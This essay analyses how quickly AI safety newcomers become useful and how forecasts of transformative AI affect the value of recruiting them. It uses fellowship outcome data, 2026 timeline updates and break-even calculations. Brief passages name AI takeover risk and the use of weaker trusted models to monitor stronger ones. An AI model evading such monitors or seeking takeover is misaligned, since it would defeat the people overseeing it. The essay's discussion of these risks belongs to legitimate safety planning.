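Asya Bergal disputes the assumption, which the sceptics and Ord both make, that a student needs several years to become useful. In a comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she called the time between getting involved and doing useful work "really short in many cases", meaning less than a year. She based this on people she had seen enter the field, including some university students. Another commenter replied that even high-school students, for whom she had made a partial exception, sometimes take less than a year.

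A lag of one year before newcomers contribute would strengthen the case for outreach a good deal. A student who joins a group in early 2027 would then have two years of useful work before a deadline in early 2030, rather than none if they needed four years.

Zephaniah Roe, the University of Chicago organiser, estimated that someone like an impressive first-year student who has never done research would take three years or more to get a job at a good research organisation. Bergal counts only the time until the first useful work, which may come well before a job. She also speaks only of "many cases", so she could be right even if most students take longer than a year. Neither has published a count, and they probably see different people. A grantmaker hears mostly about newcomers who have got far enough to want funding, while a student organiser meets everyone who comes to the first session.

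Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told Bergal that each year the field is somewhat better off because of capacity-building from that year or the year before. This gives her some support because it fits a lag of a year or two, but he was talking about the field as a whole and did not say how many newcomers it took to produce the improvement.

### Six careers

Bergal's post includes career histories of several people whose work she thinks is valuable. Neel Nanda's is in his own words, and the others are lightly edited summaries that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote from what people told Bergal. Few of the career steps have exact dates.

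| Person | First contact with the ideas | First programme | First substantial work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Aged 14, through online fiction and the forum LessWrong | Summer programme at 17 or 18; safety internships from 2020 | Research at Anthropic, after a year of internships |
| Max Nadeau | High school | Workshop in 2022, while at Harvard | Teaching and then an internship at Redwood, before he graduated |
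| Adam Kaufman | "Early age" | Reading group at Harvard, then MATS | Research at Redwood, during time off from his degree |
| Gabriel Wu | First year at Harvard, through a book | Long workshop, then a research bootcamp the following winter | Work with the Alignment Research Center, undated |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 2015, through a book | MATS, early 2023 | Safety research from 2022; founded Apollo Research after MATS |
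| Ryan Kidd | High school, and again around 2020 | Online course, then the MATS pilot | Co-leading MATS from late 2022 |

Hobbhahn's lag is seven years measured from the book, but almost nothing measured from MATS, because he had already begun contributing by then. The intervening degrees weren't wasted time, since he took the later ones to prepare for AI safety work.

Nanda's case is similar. He came across AI safety at 14 but didn't work on it until he had finished his degree in 2020, around seven years later. He nearly took a job in finance, but chose a year of safety internships instead. He describes the first internship as "kind of useless impact wise" and the second as not particularly impactful, though they taught him real skills and convinced him that he could have a career in the field. He did well in his next job, at Anthropic, which he started about a year after deciding to try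 AI safety full-time.

When to start counting how long newcomers take to contribute depends on the activity. For a book giveaway to first-year students, the count has to start when they receive the book. For a fellowship, it can start when the fellows arrive, and for a university group, it should start when a student joins.

By that measure, the Harvard students are the best evidence for Bergal's claim. At the 2022 workshop, Nadeau, who was still an undergraduate, met a Redwood researcher who offered him a teaching post on a machine-learning bootcamp and three weeks to learn the material. He stayed in the Bay Area for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected. He first contributed by teaching other newcomers, so the value of his work depended partly on what they went on to do, but the post soon led to an internship, for which he took a semester off. Kaufman met Shlegeris at a retreat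 for student groups, did MATS at Redwood and took time off from his degree to stay there.

Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, and Kaufman had long thought superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it, so the Harvard group didn't have to spend years persuading them that the subject mattered. It showed Nadeau that people were already working on the problem, and gave Kaufman friends who planned to make careers of it. A group that starts in 2027 may find more students like this than the early groups did, because AI risk is much better known. Bergal says that people now more often encounter AI safety directly, while many before 2023 first found it through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

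Kidd's entry was also quick but more ordinary, taking about two years, from around 2020 to late 2022. He was doing a doctorate in physics and already knew how to do research. He still had to take a course, and two research organisations turned him down before he joined the MATS pilot. He became one of its leaders after he sent an organiser a document on how he would improve the programme.

Bergal admits she partly cherry-picked these people. She also looked for people who had started AI safety work within the past five years and were already doing something visibly valuable. That condition excluded anyone who joined a group in 2022 and was still studying in 2026. The histories therefore show that a student can become useful quickly, but not how often this happens.

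### What training programmes report

MATS, the fellowship that Hobbhahn, Kaufman and Kidd attended, has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research, for a total of 78%.

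A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni. The true share still working in the field could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were, to about 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it, so the share was probably below the 78% found among respondents, but the survey can't show by how much. The survey did reach some people who were struggling, including one who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that it was worth continuing.

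Publications give a better idea of how quickly newcomers contribute, although they vary in importance. In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. A post can be useful, and a beginner can write one within weeks, but it is a much lower bar than a conference paper or a job.

The choice of milestone matters even more in MATS's follow-up of scholars who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. Within five months of leaving, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. That is weaker support for Bergal than it sounds, because only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate and 17% had not found employment by December 2024. Most of the scholars had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned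 to and succeeded.

Very few of these scholars had reached Roe's milestone after five months, even though they were far more experienced than a first-year student. Many may have reached Bergal's, since 75% had published results in some form. Mentors had been more hopeful about jobs, telling MATS that 41% of the scholars they evaluated in the winter 2023–24 programme could receive an offer from an AI safety team within a year. That forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, since a scholar who could get an offer might prefer a doctorate. Still, it takes time to become good enough for a job, and more time to get one.

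*Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned MATS analysis from May 2026, uses a tracker of alumni papers. Among fellows in cohort 9.0, who had had about six months to publish, 12 of 87 had at least one publication. The figure was 57 of 96 for cohorts 8.0 and 8.1 combined, and 57 of 75 for cohorts 6.0 and 6.1. Cohort 6.0 had had about two years to publish. A typical fellow therefore seems to need between six months and two years after MATS to publish a first paper. Time does not explain all of the differences, because the cohorts also differed in who joined them and what they worked on, and only 33 of 51 fellows in the older cohorts 5.0 and 5.1 had published.

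These fellows were a small, carefully chosen group. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, according to MATS (2026). In the 2024 survey, 60% of respondents already had a master's degree or a doctorate. MATS accepts technical researchers who have never worked on machine learning, but it expects them to show strong reasoning and research potential. Most of these people already had years of training, which the programme's figures don't include.

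Learning is only part of the delay. In a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how it had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. A capable newcomer may spend months finding someone willing to vouch for them, and a fellowship can shorten that wait even if it teaches them little. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that it attracted the more successful alumni.

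### The numbers in the advertisements

The newest figures mostly come from notices meant to attract applicants. In its call for the summer 2026 programme, MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Everyone in that group had had at least a year to find such work, so the figure shows how many stay but gives little evidence of how quickly they started. Another MATS notice for the same programme gives about 80% for alumni in general, without the pre-2025 limit.

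BlueDot Impact makes the claim closest to Bergal's, that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course of 25 to 40 hours. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 review of such claims, objects that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or explain its method. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so a quarter would be over 2,500 people, yet it also says that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Either the 25% applies only to some of the graduates, or "impactful roles" include many jobs outside what BlueDot regards as the field.

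The same review found that LASR Labs, a research programme, claims that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. Talos, which prepares people for policy careers, gives a figure of 58 out of 83 alumni, or 70%, in an appeal for donations. Neither has published a full report on its results. MATS and ARENA have, and the review notes that their figures are lower. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among its alumni's destinations in its 2025 annual report. Those are influential places, but the list doesn't show what share of alumni succeeded.

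Christopher Clay's independent count, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, avoids some of these problems. It examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI and Talos, and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay calls the result directional, because he produced it quickly and had no formal definition of AI safety work. The sample also leaves out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field may be less likely to mention it.

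Clay also found that 11% of the fellows later did another fellowship. He thinks this is inefficient, since none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more senior than the others. A commenter thought it reasonable that some people need three months of funding and mentorship to change careers, some need six, and others change later or not at all. Three to six months is plausible for people who were nearly ready. Only 12% of the fellows had done an AI safety fellowship before, so most had prepared elsewhere.

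### The people who never arrive

None of these programmes reports the median time from starting to contributing when dropouts are included. That median may not exist, because if fewer than half of the students who attend an introductory course ever contribute, the median student never does. This could easily be true at Georgia Tech, where most participants in the introductory course never become engaged members of the group. An organiser needs to know both how many of her recruits will eventually contribute and how long they will take.

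Student groups seldom know how they affect their members' careers either. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes the first academic year of a group at the University of British Columbia. Its founders had hoped to interest one to three students, and more than 50 people took part in its programmes. But the post describes the group's effect on their careers as unclear, and offers a guess, based on limited evidence, that it was "significant but not huge".

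Even a careful observer could underestimate how long newcomers take to contribute by looking too soon. Among students who joined in 2024, only those who took two years or less can have become useful by 2026. The slower ones are still studying, and the observer can't yet distinguish them from those who will never contribute.

The growth of the field makes quick entry look more common than it is. Suppose half of each year's newcomers become useful after one year and the other half after five, and that each intake is 50% larger than the one before. The intake of five years ago was then about a fifth the size of last year's, so among people who become useful this year, the quick ones outnumber the slow ones by about five to one. A grantmaker who judges by the new contributors she meets would conclude that the great majority of newcomers become useful within a year, when only half do.

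Bergal may be right about the cases she has seen, but an organiser who applied her "less than a year" to a whole intake would probably expect too much. The organiser could check by recording the name of everyone who attends in September 2027, including those who never return, and finding out every six months what they have done. Clay suggests that his own data could show how many fellows remain in the field one, two or three years after a fellowship. That would be worth knowing, but the measurement would still begin long after most students first heard of AI safety.

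### Undergraduates or graduate students

Some newcomers may contribute much sooner than others. The guide for student organisers favours graduate students and skilled researchers, and Georgia Tech's organisers also plan to spend less time training new undergraduates.

One reader of the guide thought it exaggerated the difference. The reader argued that relative newcomers have often done some of the field's best work, and that undergraduates will often seem better prospects than graduate students if an organiser looks two years ahead. The guide's author found this encouraging because undergraduates are easier to involve.

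Nadeau and Kaufman are examples of what the reader had in mind, and their careers suggest one reason undergraduates might be faster. Both could take time away from a degree when an opportunity came. A doctoral student has a thesis to finish and a supervisor who may not care about AI safety. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey said that taking time away for unrelated work had slightly affected relations with their supervisor. Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to pursue AI safety, but not everyone can do so without losing their funding or place.

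In data on fellows, graduate students have less of an advantage than one might expect. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared mentors' ratings of fellows with information from the fellows' applications, including their level of education. In three cohorts, of 57, 67 and 55 fellows, this information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three. Scores on a coding test helped predict who would get into MATS, but not how mentors would rate the fellows.

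The ratings don't show that undergraduates in general do as well as graduate students, because MATS had already rejected most applicants. An undergraduate who gets in probably has some unusual strength that makes up for having less education, so education can look unimportant among fellows even if it matters a great deal among applicants. The ratings also measure only the quality of work during the programme, not how long the fellows took to get there.

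Undergraduates also differ widely in research experience. A Georgia Tech organiser told Roe that more than 95% of the new undergraduates who choose to do research with the group have already had some exposure to technical research. Roe wants student groups to give complete beginners their first research experience, because they have a fairly low chance of getting into SPAR, a remote programme that pairs people with research mentors. The Georgia Tech organiser wants to reserve research places for the strongest students, and thinks the important step is a first publication related to AI safety, which can greatly shorten the time to a full-time job.

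On this evidence, a typical graduate student in a relevant subject will probably be ready before a typical first-year undergraduate, but an undergraduate who has already done research may be ready before either. An organiser with few places would do better to set applicants a small research task than to choose by degree. MATS has had difficulty predicting mentors' ratings, which suggests that the organiser will still often choose badly.

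### Contributions that don't need a researcher

Nearly all of these figures concern research, where beginners have the most to learn. Some commenters on Bergal's post think this gives a distorted picture of the field. One argues that people in AI safety have most of their impact by helping others understand the risk and what might reduce it, and very little through their research. This commenter also thinks newcomers don't need five years of research to be useful, partly because they can use AI models to help fill gaps in their knowledge. Another points out that recruiters increasingly look for policy researchers, managers, communicators and people who can run operations.

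People can bring skills for these jobs from elsewhere. Aric Floyd had worked as a film and television actor before a 2022 workshop persuaded him that AI safety was important. He later became the host of *AI in Context*, 80,000 Hours' video series. He needed to learn about AI risk, but he already knew how to speak to a camera.

Students have also done quick work of this kind. In the 2024–25 academic year, the Georgia Tech group answered two US government requests for comment on its AI plans. The organisers say they chose about 12 people, who held "panicked meetings" and wrote the responses over roughly three weeks. It was the first time the group had directly involved public policy students and faculty, and they later formed a working group on AI governance.

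The students took three weeks to produce something, but it may not have been useful, because officials may have ignored both responses. The same doubt applies to a beginner's LessWrong post or a fellow's first paper. A lag of less than a year is most plausible for small contributions, so an organiser who relies on such a short lag should value her recruits' early work as small contributions.

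## How much value a delay costs under different forecasts

A student who needs five years to become useful contributes less than one who needs a single year, and the size of the difference depends on when transformative AI arrives. The simple calculation below gives a rough illustration of the difference using round inputs, and is not a published estimate.

### From one date to many

If the researcher knew the date of the deadline, she could subtract a student's lag from the years left. Suppose instead that she thinks the deadline is equally likely to fall in early 2030 or early 2040. A student who is ready in early 2032 has either no time or eight years before the deadline, an average of four years. A student who is ready in early 2035 has either no time or five years, an average of two and a half. Using the average deadline of early 2035 would give only three years for the first student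 and none for the second.

She can get the same answers by adding up probabilities. In each of the eight years from 2032 to 2039 there is a 50% chance that the deadline has not yet passed, and eight halves make four. The method works for any forecast. If *S*(*t*) is the probability that the deadline has not passed *t* years from now, a recruit with a lag of *L* years can expect

*S*(*L*) + *S*(*L* + 1) + *S*(*L* + 2) + …

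years of useful work. This sum slightly overstates the total, because the deadline can fall partway through a year, so the figures that follow use the area under the curve of *S* instead.

### The same chance every year

The easiest forecast to calculate with gives transformative AI the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not arrived already. The probability that the deadline is still ahead then shrinks like a radioactive sample, halving over each period as long as the median. If the median is *m* years away,

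*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*).

If the median forecast for transformative AI is two years away, the chance that it arrives is about 29% each year. That chance is about 16% for a median of four years and about 6% for a median of twelve. With a median of *m* years and a lag of *L* years before a recruit starts useful work, the recruit can expect 2^(−*L*/*m*) × *m*/ln 2 years of useful work, where ln 2 is about 0.69. With no lag, the recruit could expect *m*/ln 2 years, so the share of value that remains after the lag is 2^(−*L*/*m*).

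The table compares this with a deadline on a known date. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was roughly four years, and Ord's was twelve. The two-year case represents someone who expects AI sooner than either did then.

| Years until deadline | Lag in years | Value left if the date is known | Value left if that is the median and the yearly chance is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 71% |
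| 2 | 5 | 0% | 18% |
| 2 | 8 | 0% | 6% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 84% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 42% |
| 4 | 8 | 0% | 25% |
| 12 | 1 | 92% | 94% |
| 12 | 5 | 58% | 75% |
| 12 | 8 | 33% | 63% |

With a median forecast of four years, a five-year lag leaves 42% of the value on average, whereas it would leave nothing if transformative AI were certain to arrive in four years. The recruit is ready too late to contribute in 58% of cases, and in the rest has an average of nearly six years to work before transformative AI arrives.

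The disagreement between Bergal and the sceptics about how long newcomers take to start contributing therefore matters most to people who expect AI soon. Under a forecast with a median of two years, a recruit who needs one year is worth four times as much as one who needs five. With a median of four years the ratio is two, and with a median of twelve it is only about 1.3. If half of an intake needs one year and half needs five, the faster half supplies 80% of the expected work under the two-year forecast. An organiser who accepts that forecast could gain more by identifying applicants who are nearly ready than by attracting more applicants.

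### Forecasts with longer tails

Real forecasts don't give transformative AI the same chance of arriving every year. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms: 28% for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Under this distribution, a recruit who starts useful work in January 2033 has a 37% chance of starting before transformative AI arrives, and one who starts in January 2037 has a 24% chance.

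A constant yearly chance with the same median would give about 31% and 15%, so Kokotajlo's forecast gives slow routes better odds. This is because his forecast has a long tail, with a 10% chance of arrival after 2050, compared with little more than 1% under a constant chance. The tail also gives late starters more time to work. If the deadline hasn't passed by January 2033, his figures imply a 65% chance that it is still at least four years away, compared with 50% under a constant chance.

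Ord's own forecast is much more favourable. He gives a 1 in 5 chance of arrival by spring 2031 and a median of 2038. If the cumulative chance rises in a straight line between those points, work that starts in January 2033 has about a 72% chance of being in time, and work that starts in January 2037 has about a 56% chance. Erdil's median of 2045, with a constant yearly chance of arrival, gives about 78% and 67%. Starting four years later removes about a third of the chance of being in time on Kokotajlo's forecast, a little over a fifth on Ord's and about a seventh on Erdil's.

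The three forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. Kokotajlo is forecasting when AI will match the best human experts, Erdil when it will fully automate remote work, and Ord when it will transform the world in the way he has in mind. AI might reach Kokotajlo's milestone some time before Ord's. None of the three dates is exactly when a particular person's work stops mattering.

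### How the forecasts moved in 2026

Kokotajlo's distribution has also gone out of date since Ord used it. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027* and publishes new forecasts every few months. Its main milestone for much of 2026 was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August it was November 2027. His median had moved about two years earlier in well under a year. In that time, a student who joined a group at the start of the year would barely have finished an introductory course and a first project.

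*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains the August forecast in detail, and the forecast shows why such dates move so easily. One of its methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put it at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, a gain of 19, and that the gain doubles every five months. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

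Small changes to the inputs shift the forecast date considerably. A doubling time of three and a half months, close to what surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested, would bring the date forward to late 2027. If the present uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range that the evaluation organisation METR found in a study of programmers, the date would slip to about May 2029. METR thought its figure was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo suspected that Anthropic's employees overestimate their uplift.

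In November the team moved its forecasts earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines on the team, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

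The biggest reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress by 1.7 times. In their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

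| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| Halstead, in the same update | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 |
| Lifland, in the same update | Automated Coder | 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 |
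| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
| Erdil, as Ord reports | Full automation of remote work | 50% by 2045 |

Larger groups of forecasters have moved in the same direction, though from much later dates. Ord reproduces a chart in which the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 over five years. He also describes surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. Their combined estimate of the time until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by about 30% in one year, but the times they found credible still ranged from years to centuries.

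### How far to trust the early dates

Under the November forecasts, slow recruitment would lose most of its value. A newcomer who starts at the beginning of 2027 and needs one year would have a 35–65% chance of being ready before AI can automate all white-collar work. If the yearly chance of AI reaching that point is constant and fitted to the same range, recruiting someone who needs five years would keep about 15% of its value at the optimistic end and about 1% at the pessimistic end.

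Those last two figures are probably too harsh, because the formula again understates the chance that AI arrives late. In the August forecasts, a constant yearly chance with Lifland's median for the Automated Coder would put the 90% point around the end of 2037, but he put it in October 2070. For Halstead, the formula gives 2034, but his own answer was 2050. Only Kokotajlo's forecast was close, with a 90% point about six months earlier than the formula's. Two people who both give AI an even chance of arriving before 2028 could therefore disagree completely about the value of a five-year route, if one thinks that AI will otherwise arrive by 2030 and the other thinks that progress might then stall for decades.

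The November dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. Lifland and his colleagues want companies and governments to do so, and an organiser who thinks this might happen should expect more time than the forecast implies. The forecasters published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they don't think any would overturn their main conclusions. They also could not confidently explain why their earlier model had failed to predict the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that outsiders can't fully check the METR report behind those conclusions, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back.

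The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting to it. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also distinguishes several events that people conflate, including the automation of AI research, a visible AI takeover, and a point of no return like the one Rodriguez fears. The last of these is the closest to a deadline for an organiser, and Mowshowitz thinks it could realistically come in 2027 but probably won't. He thinks a good plan shouldn't need more time than that and should have a fallback if AI takes longer.

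Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the early dates rest on the wrong data. Many forecasts extrapolate METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. Naam argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work because a computer must be able to grade them, and that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in practice. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. However, that trend covers only four months at one company, and Naam used little if any data from Anthropic, the company METR had studied, because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures.

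Forecasters' recent record gives some reason to discount the later dates too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with the last 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still predicted progress that was too slow, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd suggests that stretching their six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have worked fairly well.

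Todd and Naam could both be right, because AI may have progressed faster than most predictions and still be further from replacing researchers than the benchmarks suggest. Todd's record covers only 18 months, and a forecaster who predicted too little progress over that period might still be right about 2045. An organiser has good reason to expect transformative AI sooner than she did in the spring, but not to treat 2027 as certain.

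### How many recruits match a year of research

The researcher can now ask how many recruits a year of organising would have to add before it matched a year of her own research. Each recruit supplies 2^(−*L*/*m*) × *m*/ln 2 expected years of work. To equal one year, she needs

*n* = 1 / [2^(−*L*/*m*) × *m*/ln 2]

recruits. For a lag of five years and a median of four, *n* is about 0.4. She would break even with two recruits from every five years of organising, or with a 40% chance of adding one recruit in a single year. For a lag of eight years and a median of two, she would need about 5.5 recruits from one year.

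These recruits are as able as she is and would never have contributed without her. The formula also counts every year of work equally, regardless of who does it or when AI arrives, and assumes careers last until the deadline, however late that is. With a median of twelve years and no lag, it counts an average of more than seventeen years of work per recruit, which is generous in a field that people often leave. The next table shows the results if each recruit stops after ten useful years.

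| Median in years | Lag in years | Recruits needed, no career limit | Recruits needed, ten-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The ten-year limit makes little difference when AI is near, because few recruits would have reached ten years anyway. With a median forecast of twelve years, the limit more than doubles the number needed, but that number stays well below one.

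Changing the shape of the forecast makes a bigger difference. For slow routes, the shape is the most important part of a forecast, and a median alone doesn't show it. Suppose the researcher is sure the deadline will come within eight years and thinks every date in that period equally likely. Her median is still four years, but a recruit with a five-year lag can expect only about seven months of useful work. She would need 1.8 such recruits instead of 0.4, and no number of recruits with an eight-year lag would be enough.

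The formula is also slightly biased against organising, because it assumes that the researcher's own year of work will certainly be in time. With a median of two years, there is a fair chance that the deadline arrives before her year is over, so she can expect only about 0.85 of a useful year. The number of eight-year recruits she needs then falls from 5.5 to 4.7. That is still a lot to add in one year, and whether real groups add even one such recruit depends on what their members would have done otherwise.

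She may not know which forecast to believe. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to mix the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra made in 2023. Suppose she gives equal weight to a median of two years and a median of twelve, and her recruits will take eight years to become useful and then work for at most ten. She should average the expected years of work per recruit, which are about 0.2 on the early forecast and 4.8 on the late one. The average is 2.5 years, so she needs only 0.4 recruits to break even. Averaging the two break-even numbers, 5.7 and 0.2, would wrongly suggest that she needs about three.

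Nearly all of those 2.5 years come from the late forecast. A recruiter who thinks early dates are more likely can therefore still have good reason to run a slow programme, as long as she takes the late dates seriously at all. On these assumptions, one recruit with an eight-year lag is worth less than a year of her research only if she is more than 80% sure of the two-year forecast.

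## Whether effort counts for more if AI arrives early or late

In the break-even figures, a year of work has the same value whenever transformative AI arrives, but its actual value may depend on the date. Suppose the researcher gives a 25% chance to arrival by the end of 2028 and a 75% chance to arrival later. If a year of work does four times as much good in the early case, work aimed at that case has an expected value of 1 (25% of 4), against 0.75 (75% of 1) for work aimed at the later case, so she should plan for early arrival even though it is less likely.

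She also needs more recruits to match her own research if work counts for more when AI arrives early. With equal weight on forecasts with medians of two and twelve years, 0.4 recruits with an eight-year lag matched a year of her research. If work counts for three times as much when the two-year forecast is right, she needs about 0.75, because her own year gains the extra value but most of the recruits' years come too late to do so. One such recruit would be worth less than her year only if work counted for more than about 4.6 times as much under the two-year forecast.

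### Reasons to favour early or late dates

People who focus on early arrival usually give two reasons. First, if AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so many of the most useful tasks will remain undone. Second, the risk of AI taking control from humans is probably higher, so a safety researcher has more risk to reduce. Some of the most promising safety methods use weaker, trusted AI models to monitor stronger ones, and these work less well if capabilities rise very quickly.

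Forethought also notes that many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, which could adopt their ideas quickly. The researchers would have less influence over a US government project, and less still over a Chinese one.

If transformative AI arrives later, the field will have more time to raise money, train people and work out what it should be doing. Researchers have analysed some dangers in depth only in the last few years, including a small group using AI to stage a coup. With another decade, they might find much better ways to prevent these dangers.

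These reasons partly work against each other. A field six times its present size would achieve more in total, but each extra member would probably add less, because other people would already be doing the most important work. Someone choosing what to do next year should care about how much an extra member adds, since leverage is a measure of what her own effort adds.

### Forethought's three scenarios

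Forethought's January 2026 note, which rated outreach to students much less valuable if AI comes in 2027, is mainly an attempt to compare leverage across three possible dates for the full automation of AI research. It describes a different world for each date.

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, and AI then improves very fast, mostly through better software. Governments and most industries have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreement exists. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but can't spend most of the money in time.
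- **End of 2035.** The United States is still the likelier leader, but China has a substantial chance. Other companies may have overtaken today's leaders. Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's, and progress after automation is probably slower.
- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had 20 more years to learn and save, but may struggle to find good uses for its money if the field is crowded or most of the important work is happening in China.

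Forethought then separates two ways of making the future better. Someone can reduce the risk of an AI takeover, or can improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup. Each benefit is a product of two terms:

benefit of reducing takeover risk = reduction in the risk × value of a future without takeover

benefit of improving the future = increase in its value × probability of avoiding takeover

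Preventing an AI takeover in 2027 achieves less if the survivors are likely to end up under a worldwide dictatorship, so a researcher has to ask both how much risk she can remove and how well things would go afterwards.

Two contributors to the note, Mia and Will, estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on no takeover and on everything in the rows above it going well.

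| Probability | Mia: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Will: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all the world's resources | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They don't go wrong in working out or combining their values | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
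| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

The future is worth about 30% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Mia's figures, and about 50% more by Will's. Both think very fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They rate 2045 lower than 2035 mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then.

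Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. This lowers her estimated advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%, but doesn't affect the comparison with 2027.

The figures also have bigger weaknesses. Will values the best scenario at only a quarter of what Mia does. They agree on which date is best, but not independently, since Will credits Mia with one of his arguments. Before doing the calculation, both had expected the latest dates to look best. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Forethought values the method more than the numbers.

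### Researchers, funders and organisers

Under the 30–50% estimate, a safety researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would reach that threshold.

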